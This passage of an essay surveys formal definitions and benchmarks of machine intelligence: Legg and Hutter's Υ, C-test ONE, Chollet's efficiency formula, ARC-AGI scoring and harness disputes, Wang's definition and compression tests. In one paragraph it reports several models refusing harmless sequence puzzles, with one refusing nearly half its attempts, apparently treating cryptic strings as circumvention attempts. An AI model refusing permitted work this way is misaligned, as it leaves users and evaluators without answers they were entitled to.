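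The results also stayed much the same when Legg and Veness made small changes to the reference machine. They used tapes with 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, and wrote the observation before the reward instead of after it. BF was the first machine they tried, which gave them some hope that it wasn't a special case. This is the best evidence that Hibbard's pathological machines are not a problem in ordinary practice, but it comes from variations on a single language.

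AIQ approximates Υ fairly closely, so its results are more direct evidence about the formula than those of the 2011 experiment. They show that a version of the formula can run on a real computer and rank simple learners in a plausible order, but not that the quantity deserves to be called intelligence, which Legg and Veness say no experiment could show. All the agents were reinforcement learners or baselines for them, and no people or animals were tested. MC-AIXI's first place is unsurprising, since it approximates AIXI.

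### Sampling from games

Few people care about random BF programs. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed instead sampling games written in a special game description language. They deliberately favored tasks that people already find meaningful, and accepted some loss of generality in return.

They add the logarithm of a game's running time to the length of its description, as in Kt, though the description need not be the shortest one. Their more original step is to give each agent a fixed time budget. The agent spends part of it learning, with no rewards counted, and then switches irreversibly to a phase in which its average reward per game becomes its score. They argue against dividing reward by time used, because a "hyperactive" agent could then get a very high score from a tiny reward by acting at random extremely fast.

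The agent chooses when to end the learning phase, so one that reasons everything out in advance can skip it, while one that evolves its strategy by trial and error can spend nearly the whole budget on it. If testers measured improvement between early and late attempts, an agent could gain by playing badly at first. If they averaged scores over all attempts, an agent would have reason to avoid useful experiments.

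The budgets vary too. In a round of eight games, four would have the basic budget, one would have eight times as much and the others would fall in between. The procedure then doubles the number of games and continues for as long as the tester likes.

Schaul and colleagues only sketched this benchmark and did not include a table of scores. Because it has a separate learning phase, it penalizes slow learners such as MC-AIXI less than Υ does, but this also makes it a different measure from Υ rather than a closer approximation of it.

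### A C-test for language models

Tests based on algorithmic information theory remained rare after 2011. François Chollet's ARC puzzles drew on the theory, but Hernández-Orallo notes that their designers don't use it to make or grade the puzzles. A 2026 test called SuperARC also uses sequences of increasing complexity, most of them binary. When asked for the pattern behind a sequence, language models mostly gave the equivalent of an instruction to print it. Hernández-Orallo, whose own test is a rival to SuperARC, finds this unsurprising because SuperARC doesn't require its sequences to have one clearly best continuation.

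That test, C-test ONE, appeared in October 2026. It keeps the series puzzles but replaces the imaginary three-register computer with a large language model as the reference machine. The programs that the model runs are now English phrases, such as "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each element".

The number of bits a phrase adds depends on the probability the model assigns it given the start of the series. A phrase with a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10 bits. If the model then generates 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) while working out the answer, the base-2 logarithm of that number adds 8 bits, for a total of 18. If the model can continue the series without a hint, the phrase is empty and adds nothing, so only the running time counts. The easiest items total about 8 bits.

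The phrase about elements produces H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O and so on. After six letters, "repeat H, H, L, B, B, C forever" fits equally well, so the test has to show more letters. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast commercial model from Google, wrote the series and looked for such rival rules. Of its 151 series, 107 came out the same on repeated runs. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine, 71 of them had no rival of similar complexity. Qwen3-14B could continue 51 of those correctly when given a suitable hint or rule, and these are the "certified" items.

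The last step lets a weak examiner test a stronger examinee. Following a rule is much easier than discovering it, so Qwen3-14B can confirm answers it couldn't have found.

Twelve models then received the opening terms and had to supply the next five. Partly correct answers earned no credit. On the 71 items, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 59.2% over three attempts, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 57.3%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 31.9%. Two small open models scored below 9%.

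Difficulty in bits predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.79 on the 51 certified items. Using only the phrase's length in bits, without running time, gives −0.78, and counting the characters in an item's description gives between −0.67 and −0.70. The experiment therefore supports grading by description length better than it supports Levin's addition of running time. For the ten of the twelve models listed in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many other benchmarks, ability on this scale had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the index.

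Hernández-Orallo repeated the grading with two other reference machines:

| Reference machine | Certified items | Correlation with success, all models | Correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 | −0.65 |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 38 | −0.72 | −0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 | −0.27 |

The weakest machine, Qwen3-8B, couldn't follow the rules for many complex items, so it certified few that would be hard for a strong model. But all three machines put the twelve examinees in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. This is a more varied check than changing the tape in BF. However, all three are language models trained on human text, so much of what is simple for one is presumably simple for the others.

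A reference machine's measure of difficulty partly reflects its own quirks. Hernández-Orallo gave Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning the 28 items that both had certified. Each machine's measure predicted that machine's mistakes better than the other's measure did, while the two measures predicted the mistakes of the twelve other models about equally well. The effect was clear for Qwen3-14B and small for Phi-4-reasoning. For this reason, he keeps reference machines out of the rankings, but he includes Gemini 3.6 Flash, which wrote the items and judged the replies.

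The most ambitious claim is that the test has room to measure future models. On a curve fitted to its results, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item is at 380. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between them a "supra-intelligence window". Only ten items lie in it, though, and some models failed there because they refused to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213 attempts on the 71 items, perhaps because its safety filters classified cryptic strings as attempts to get round them. The three Anthropic models with high refusal rates refused at least once on eight of the ten hardest items. Hernández-Orallo reran these models with a fallback that passes refused questions to another model, which supplied roughly two fifths of the answers credited to Fable. Treating the remaining non-answers as missing data left the overall correlation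 at −0.79, so the grading of difficulty is more robust than some individual scores.

C-test ONE supports the idea that complexity in bits can predict which series language models will get wrong, at least for series in English that lean towards Western culture. It gives no direct support to Υ, because its items are passive and involve no rewards. It also grades items by how hard the answer is to find, whereas Υ weights environments by their complexity. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step and would grade them by the complexity of a winning strategy, not of the game itself. Such a test would involve action, but its weights would still differ from Υ's.

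## Chollet's definition: efficiency at acquiring skills

A high score on letter series doesn't show whether a language model is good at discovering rules or trained on many similar series. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, builds a definition of intelligence around this difference in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that we can infer little about a system's intelligence from its skill at a task unless we also know how much knowledge and practice it needed to acquire that skill.

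### How developers can buy skill

According to Chollet, developers can "buy" skill either by writing their own knowledge of a task into the program, as with Deep Blue, or by supplying more training data. To show that data can be enough, he imagines a program that stores situations together with the right action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and takes the action listed there. This program hardly generalises, but with unlimited examples of a video game it could still play well, because almost every situation would closely resemble one it had stored.

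One of his real examples is OpenAI Five. OpenAI trained this program on 45,000 years' worth of play at Dota 2, a team battle game, and it beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win within days. The program also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

High skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things in the same way. A chess program plays well because its engineers did the learning. Chollet says such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

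Chollet quotes Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition and divides it into two parts. "Achieving goals" is about skill, and "in a wide range of environments" is about generality, which implies an ability to learn tasks that nobody specified in advance. He doesn't object to the second part, but he rejects measuring every possible agent on one absolute scale. He writes that a human frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary".

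Chollet argues that human intelligence is specialised, much as physical fitness is. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but no human body can function on the surface of Venus. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. Legg and Hutter could accept all this and still want a single scale, since they never claimed that people would be near the top of it. Chollet's stronger argument is that every measure needs a scope, and that tasks relevant to people are the only scope we can assess at present. Leike and Hutter's results on reference machines support this argument. If the choice of machine can put almost any agent at the top, then that choice gives Υ a scope too.

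### The formula, term by term

Chollet attributes intelligence to a learner and skill to the program it produces. The learner trains on a task and then outputs this "skill program", which must handle new situations without the learner's help. For a neural network, the training procedure is the learner and the trained network is the skill program.

The definition's scope is the set of tasks on which we want to compare learners, and each task has a value, ω (omega), for how much we care about it. The skill threshold, θ (theta), is the score at which we count a task as solved. A curriculum, C, is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in a learner's training.

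The other three parts use Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the threshold on some task, and let K(S) be its length in bits. K(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given x as input.

Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the learner already contains before training:

P = [K(S) − K(S | learner)] / K(S).

Experience, E, is the relevant new information a learner receives in training. At each step, Chollet measures how many bits of the information the learner still lacks could be supplied by the new data. He adds up these amounts over the curriculum and divides the total by K(S). Noise adds nothing, and neither does repeating a lesson the learner has already absorbed. A slow learner accumulates more experience because the same information is still new to it the second time.

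Generalisation difficulty, GD, measures how far the solution differs from the simplest thing that would have worked in training. If T is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations, then

GD = K(S | T, learner) / K(S).

(Chollet describes this as the share of the solution that T explains, but his formula gives the share T leaves unexplained, and his discussion requires the formula's version.) He illustrates it with points on a line. The point at −0.75 has the label "false" and the point at 0.15 has the label "true", so one of the shortest rules that fit is "true if positive". The next point, at −0.1, has the label "true", so the rule gets it wrong. A program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, but is longer.

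The whole formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)].

The sum covers every curriculum C that gets the learner to the threshold, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. A learner that reaches the threshold only half the time so scores lower than one that always does. Apart from the weights, each task contributes skill times generalisation difficulty, divided by priors plus experience.

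Chollet's measure gives a learner almost no credit for solving a well-made C-test item, however hard the rule was to find. In such an item, the simplest rule that fits the letters shown is also the correct one, so T contains nearly all of S and the generalisation difficulty (GD) is close to zero. Chollet accepts that fitting the data shown should earn little credit, since he says that intelligence is not curve-fitting. But finding a simple rule in confusing data is a large part of what scientists do, and it seems strange for a measure of intelligence to give so little credit for it.

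### Equal skill from unequal experience

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long. Two learners, Quick and Slow, each start with 20 of those bits. A lesson contains the other 80, and a teacher repeats it until the learner can solve the task. Quick absorbs all 80 bits the first time. Slow absorbs 20 bits per lesson, so the first lesson offers it 80 useful bits, the second 60, the third 40 and the fourth 20. Suppose also that 50 bits of the solution are missing from the simplest program that gets the lesson right.

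| | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 1 | 4 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 80/100 = 0.8 | 200/100 = 2.0 |
| Priors plus experience | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score, if ω × θ = 1 | 0.50 | about 0.23 |

Both learners finish with equally good programs, so they would get the same score on a test of skill. But by Chollet's formula, Quick is more than twice as intelligent.

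A third learner, Prepared, has 90 of the 100 bits built in by its developers. It absorbs the last 10 at once, so its priors and experience add up to 1.0, as Quick's do. But it scores at most 0.1, because it lacks no more than 10 bits of the solution, which limits its generalisation difficulty to 10/100. In this case, prior knowledge lowers the score through the numerator, although priors appear in the denominator.

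Υ would also rank Quick above Slow, since Slow misses reward while it is learning. But Υ doesn't account for what an agent knew at the start. Prepared has the least left to learn, so it would normally collect the most reward of the three in an environment that rewards solving this task. Ned Block's look-up table can come close to the top score on Υ, but it scores close to zero on Chollet's measure because it starts with every answer.

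Like Υ, Chollet's score is incomputable and depends on a reference machine, because priors, experience and generalisation difficulty all rely on Kolmogorov complexity. Υ requires people to choose only the machine, while Chollet's score also requires them to choose the scope, the value of each task and the threshold for solving it, though these extra choices are at least explicit. The scope matters a great deal because the formula averages over tasks, so a narrow learner could beat a broad one if each were judged only on tasks it can master. Chollet therefore compares learners only on tasks that both can learn, which means the comparison doesn't measure breadth.

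For practical purposes, he recommends comparing systems with similar prior knowledge by how much experience each needs to reach the same threshold. He mentions that a definition could also include efficiency in computing time, energy and risk, and he doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. A speaker in the philosophical dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a view that seems fair, doubting that our broad everyday notion of intelligence comes down to skill-acquisition efficiency but finding it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

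### ARC-AGI-1 and 2

Along with the definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then receives a new first grid and has three attempts to produce the second exactly. In one puzzle, the rule is that a diagonal line rebounds when it hits a red obstacle.

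Chollet designed the puzzles to hold the terms of the formula steady rather than measure them. Every solver sees the same few examples, which limits experience. The puzzles are meant to require only "Core Knowledge", which some psychologists think people are born with: the ideas that objects persist and that agents have goals, and basic counting and geometry. To force solvers to generalise, Chollet gave each of the 1,000 puzzles its own rule and kept 200 private. He wrote most of the puzzles by hand because developers could reverse-engineer a program that generated them, a weakness he sees in the C-test.

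The score is the percentage of puzzles solved. It is evidence of efficient learning only if the solver's preparation was limited. Chollet conceded that he had not quantified generalisation difficulty or shown that the scores predict anything else, and he warned that "unintelligent shortcuts" might exist.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes later progress on the puzzles. Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded the foundation, which runs the benchmarks and competitions. In 2020 the best competition entry solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best score reached 53.5%, with programs that kept training during the test. Language models gained little from extra training data alone, but improved sharply once OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder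 puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first set. Its best competition entry that year scored 24%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first set and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The foundation itself doesn't take such scores at face value. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes this has happened with both sets, "either incidentally or intentionally". It cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. The test supplies grids as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data, though we can't tell from this how much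 that raised its score.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a much smaller model, with 75 million parameters, which the company designed around ARC's grid puzzles and trained only on ARC data. Training and testing took about four hours on a single chip. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% in ARC-AGI-2. These are the company's own figures, but they closely fit Chollet's argument that built-in knowledge and training data can make a system skilled at a task without making it good at learning new ones.

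### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels that build on one another. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for the competition. The foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

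The foundation also tested for novelty in a way that resembles Chollet's formula. It regarded two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore applies to people as a group, and a typical person may not finish every one.

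The scoring compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h, which is roughly the middle result among the people who completed the level. As *VISTA* (2026) gives the rule, each completed level scores

the smaller of 1.15 and (h/a)².

(The formula in the foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow about 1.32, but the paper's text also gives the maximum as 115%.) An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

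Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions per level, and an agent takes 20, 40 and 20 actions on the first three levels and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 1, so its score for the game is (1 + 0.5 + 3)/15, or 30%. A further rule limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15, so high efficiency on easy levels can't make up for failing hard ones.

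At launch the rules were slightly stricter. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline was then the score of the second-best of ten players, and that beating it earned no extra credit.

### From under 1% to 99.9% in six months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than on either earlier benchmark. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from the summer of 2026, gives the figures for the months after launch, and the ARC Prize foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the latest.

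| Model | When reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spring 2026 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the games and determines what the model can remember between moves. At launch, the foundation's policy was to report official scores without a harness, because a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. With a harness from Duke University, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves.

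OpenAI objected in July 2026. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two features of its programming interface. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, which the official set-up had discarded after every action, and the other summarises old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%, against 7.8% in the official test. That would be nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI claims a threefold one in its title, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

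According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format are not allowed, but general settings available to every customer are. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize now reports two results. Its Standard harness is the same for all companies and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's own developer designed. Astra's results on the semi-private games, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars, show how much this matters:

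| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. It also criticises the widespread comparison, which TNW's own coverage had made, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

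The Standard figure is the right one for comparing companies. Using the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Letting a model keep its own reasoning isn't cheating by the criterion Chollet gave in July. TNW's title overstates the adapter's role if it means that the adapter solved the games, because memory doesn't help a player that can't work out the rules.

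### Efficient learning or heavy preparation

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report on the previous year's competition, equates "learning efficiency" with "action efficiency", which means using fewer actions. By that standard, Astra learns more efficiently than people. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, ARC Prize's president Greg Kamradt praises how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments.

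Chollet's formula divides by both priors and experience, but the action count covers only experience within the game. A model that has practised on a million similar games and a model that has never seen one get the same score if they use the same number of actions. This is the difference between Prepared and Quick in the example above. Chollet's 2019 guidelines said that practising for a benchmark in advance should be impossible, but by the summer of 2026 the format of ARC-AGI-3 had been public for months.

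There is some evidence that Anthropic prepared Claude Opus 5 for this kind of test. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and hasn't explained its improvement on ARC-AGI-3. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be right, since practice at working out rules may well improve reasoning about them.

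Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation for either model's results because the semi-private games are not public, though the foundation admits a small risk of leaks. The foundation also tries to discount scores that come from targeting the benchmark, either with a special harness or by training on similar games. It can refuse a harness, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data.

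Counting actions is also an imperfect measure of experience. Chollet's formula excludes data that teaches the learner nothing, but ARC-AGI-3 counts every action. This includes moves made after a player has worked out the rules, so a quick learner that carries out its plan clumsily loses points. A model can also think for as long as it likes before each move. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Most of the difference between models therefore seems to come from whether they work out the rules at all. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

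Low scores are also open to doubt. The foundation intended the games to test reasoning rather than perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the results. If that is right, a model may fail because it cannot make out the objects in a grid of numbers, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it learns. The foundation replies that perception can't be what holds models back, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with the right harness. That rules out perception for that game, but the same model scored 0% on the other, which either poor perception or poor reasoning could explain.

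ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI and that it warned at launch against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation also says the series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so each version has to be replaced as models improve.

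This is a reasonable way to run a series of benchmarks, but it leaves the question about priors unanswered. Astra's score is strong evidence that it can work out unfamiliar games of this type from very little play. The score doesn't show how much of that ability came from practice on similar games, so we can't use it to place Astra on Chollet's scale. Many of the human players had presumably played video games before, too. A test Chollet suggested in 2019 would be more informative. An independent examiner devises variants of a game the system was trained on, with new rules its developers have never seen, and the test measures how much experience the system needs to master each variant.

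## Definitions based on adaptation, prediction or computing capacity

Chollet's formula counts how much data a learner needs but not how long it takes to compute an answer. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) includes limited computing power in his definition of intelligence, which is an information-processing system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

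### Too little knowledge and too little time

A system has insufficient knowledge when it has no procedure that is sure to solve the problem, and insufficient resources when it has such a procedure but can't run it, usually for lack of time. Suppose a delivery van has 20 stops, and its route planner's only exact method is to compare every possible order. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so at a billion a second the comparison would take 77 years, and the van leaves in ten minutes. The planner also has no information about which roads will be blocked that afternoon.

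A system's resources can be limited but still sufficient, as with a pocket calculator, which has all it needs for every sum it accepts. Wang therefore adds three requirements. The system must be finite, with a roughly constant amount of processing power to manage. It must work in real time, which means new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer loses value. And it must be open, which means it can't reject a task because of its content.

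Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to predict what will happen and to divide limited resources among competing tasks. He judges an adjustment by the attempt rather than the result, so it can be adaptive even if it makes things worse because the future turns out to be unlike the past. Υ allows for bad luck by averaging over all environments, but Wang can't take such an average because he refuses to assume even a probability distribution over possible futures.

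For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", like an animal's instinct or an ordinary computer program. Such an ability is often better, because a fixed routine is simpler and more efficient in a stable environment. Intelligence is useful when the environment changes slowly enough for experience to remain relevant, but nothing works in a chaotic one. Block's look-up table has no intelligence by this definition, because its entries never change.

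AIXI changes, since it learns from every response, but it fails Wang's definition because it has unlimited computing power and never has to leave anything out of consideration. Wang remarks that people don't usually think it intelligent to evaluate every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. Limiting AIXI's computation isn't enough to make it qualify. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, has a fixed limit on computation in each round, but the environment pauses while it computes, so it doesn't work in real time in Wang's sense.

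Another of Wang's objections to AIXI is less convincing. He says that if the environment is a computable probability distribution, the agent's actions can change its rewards but not the environment. In Legg and Hutter's framework, however, only the rule that connects actions to their consequences is fixed, and an action can affect every later observation as well as the rewards. An agent that burns a bridge, for example, will find no bridge there afterwards.

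Wang's program, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), follows his definition. It divides its time among many tasks according to priorities that depend on its experience, so it may answer the same question differently at different times. Past evidence gives each belief a degree of support, which new evidence can change. Wang offers no formula for scoring the intelligence of NARS or any other system. He accepts that one system can be more intelligent than another, by acquiring more forms of knowledge or adapting more efficiently, but he doubts that a fixed set of problems can always test this.

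He also concludes that a superintelligent machine would still be comprehensible. He reasons that if intelligence consists of following certain principles, the machine might solve problems that people can't, but it would follow principles its designers already understood. This doesn't follow if "comprehensible" means that people could foresee what the machine will do. A programmer can understand how a chess program searches and still be unable to predict its next move.

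Wang's definition contains no reward, but it does contain goals, in the form of tasks the system has to deal with. It doesn't require the system to succeed at them. This was one subject of the commentaries that Monett, Lewis and colleagues (2020) published in a special issue on Wang's paper, with Legg and Chollet among the contributors. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that task success should play a slightly larger role. This is reasonable because a system might revise its beliefs after every failure and never get better at anything, yet still be adapting on Wang's wording. Wang could say that such a system adapts inefficiently, but it is hard to see how anyone could tell without measuring its performance, as Υ does, to check whether it improves.

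Other commentators dispute the scope of Wang's definition. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang set out to define a field of research but defined only intelligence. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, wants a wider definition. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, adds the condition that adaptation be "discretionarily constrained".

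### Whether resource limits belong in the definition

Legg and Hutter rejected definitions of this kind in 2007 because they considered resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real agent unavoidably has limited computing power, the definition needn't mention it. If the limits are avoidable, somebody might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to say that machines built with it were not intelligent.

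Legg and Hutter make the same complaint about a test by W. D. Smith, which includes only problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (roughly, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). They suggest that if a breakthrough let agents solve some harder problems as well, those agents would be more intelligent.

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang notes that Legg and Hutter treat his definition as an example of the "wrong" case. He traces their objection to the view that intelligence is optimization, in which insufficient resources are only a nuisance.

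Legg and Hutter's example of a small-brained rat with human-level abilities doesn't count against Wang's definition, because he doesn't divide ability by brain size. The rat and a human both have too little knowledge and time for the problems they face, so both satisfy his condition.

The claim that limits are superfluous is doubtful too. Every real agent is finite, but taking longer to decide doesn't lower its Υ score, because the environment does nothing until the agent acts. A driver who takes a minute to decide to brake gets the same score as one who decides at once. Practical tests with a time limit, such as the one Schaul and colleagues designed, therefore measure something that Υ leaves out. Wang explains that psychologists rarely mention resource limits because they compare people with people, and all people have such limits. The omission matters when the comparison includes an agent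 like AIXI.

Legg and Hutter have a stronger case when they call Wang's definition "wrong". It does seem odd to deny that a machine is intelligent just because it never has to hurry. Wang replies by appealing to ordinary usage, saying that every intelligence test he knows of has an explicit or implicit time limit. That is weak evidence, since an examiner also needs a time limit to finish the examination.

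Wang's definition might also seem to imply that a faster computer could make a system less intelligent, by giving it enough time for everything it has to do. He can largely avoid this implication, because an open system with finite computing power will always meet some task that is too big for it. The disagreement then applies only to machines that nobody can build. It still matters which ideal researchers work towards, as Wang says. He doesn't call Legg and Hutter's definition mistaken, and he admires its exactness and simplicity, but he thinks it is less fruitful than his own and further from ordinary usage.

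Legg and Hutter say a key goal of AI is to find algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation, but they treat this efficiency as a separate quantity from intelligence.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel informally defined intelligence as "Achieving complex goals in complex environments", which Legg and Hutter quote and which is close to their own definition. In 2010 he proposed formal variants of Υ. One separates the goal from the environment and weights each by its relevance, whereas Υ weights by complexity alone. Another also divides the agent's performance by the resources it uses.

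Weighting by relevance has much the same effect as Hibbard's proposal to favour worlds like ours. It makes the choice of goals explicit, and two people who care about different things will get different rankings. Dividing by resources is a bigger problem, because it can rank very simple systems above far more capable ones. Suppose a person and the clever rat both have a weighted performance of 0.6, but the person uses 100 units of resources and the rat uses 1. The person scores 0.006 and the rat 0.6, which is the result Legg and Hutter considered absurd. A device about as sophisticated as a thermostat, with a performance of 0.01 and a thousandth of a unit of resources, would score 10, higher than either. It seems better to report resource use next to the score than to divide by it.

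### Prediction and compression

A system can also be scored on how well it predicts, without any reward. Prediction is closely related to compression, because a good predictor can be used to store text in fewer bits. If a program gives the next character a probability p, storing that character takes about log₂(1/p) bits. A character with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 takes 4. A program that gives equal probability to 26 letters and a space needs about 4.75 bits per character.

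Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test with text compression. According to Legg and Hutter, the best programs of 2007 needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people, who can use general knowledge and follow the argument of a text, needed about 1. The Hutter Prize applied the idea to 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. At one byte per character, an extract of that size would shrink to about 19 megabytes at the programs' rate and 12.5 at the human rate.

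Legg and Hutter argue that a program extremely good at compressing dialogue could pass the Turing test. A machine fails that test by writing something a person would be unlikely to write, and the program could identify such sentences. Later results support this argument. Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, have passed versions of the test, though developers also train them in other ways.

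Prediction tasks are among the environments in Υ. In these tasks, the agent's actions are its guesses, and correct guesses earn reward. A compression test therefore covers only part of what Υ covers, because it leaves out every environment where the agent's actions change what happens next. Legg and Hutter say that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". They also doubt that a powerful compressor could easily be turned into a general-purpose AI.

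A compressor doesn't have to pursue a goal, but somebody has to choose the text it compresses. Legg and Hutter observe that a young child knows a lot about how to get along in the world, and that almost none of it would help to compress an encyclopedia. The choice of text determines which knowledge counts, much as the weights in Υ determine how much each environment counts. The score also treats every bit as equally important, so a program gains as much by predicting punctuation as by predicting facts. The tester also has to count the length of the program itself, or a program that already contained the whole text would win.

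Chen compares six types of definition and finds those based on prediction strong in explanatory power and testability, but thinks they don't adequately explain how predictions relate to behaviour and benefit. Someone who correctly predicts rain but leaves their umbrella at home gains nothing from the prediction. Chen's own definition, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, therefore combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions.

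AIXI also combines prediction with planning for reward, but Υ measures only the final reward, so an agent gets no credit for a correct prediction it can't use. Chen, by contrast, counts prediction as a component of intelligence in its own right.

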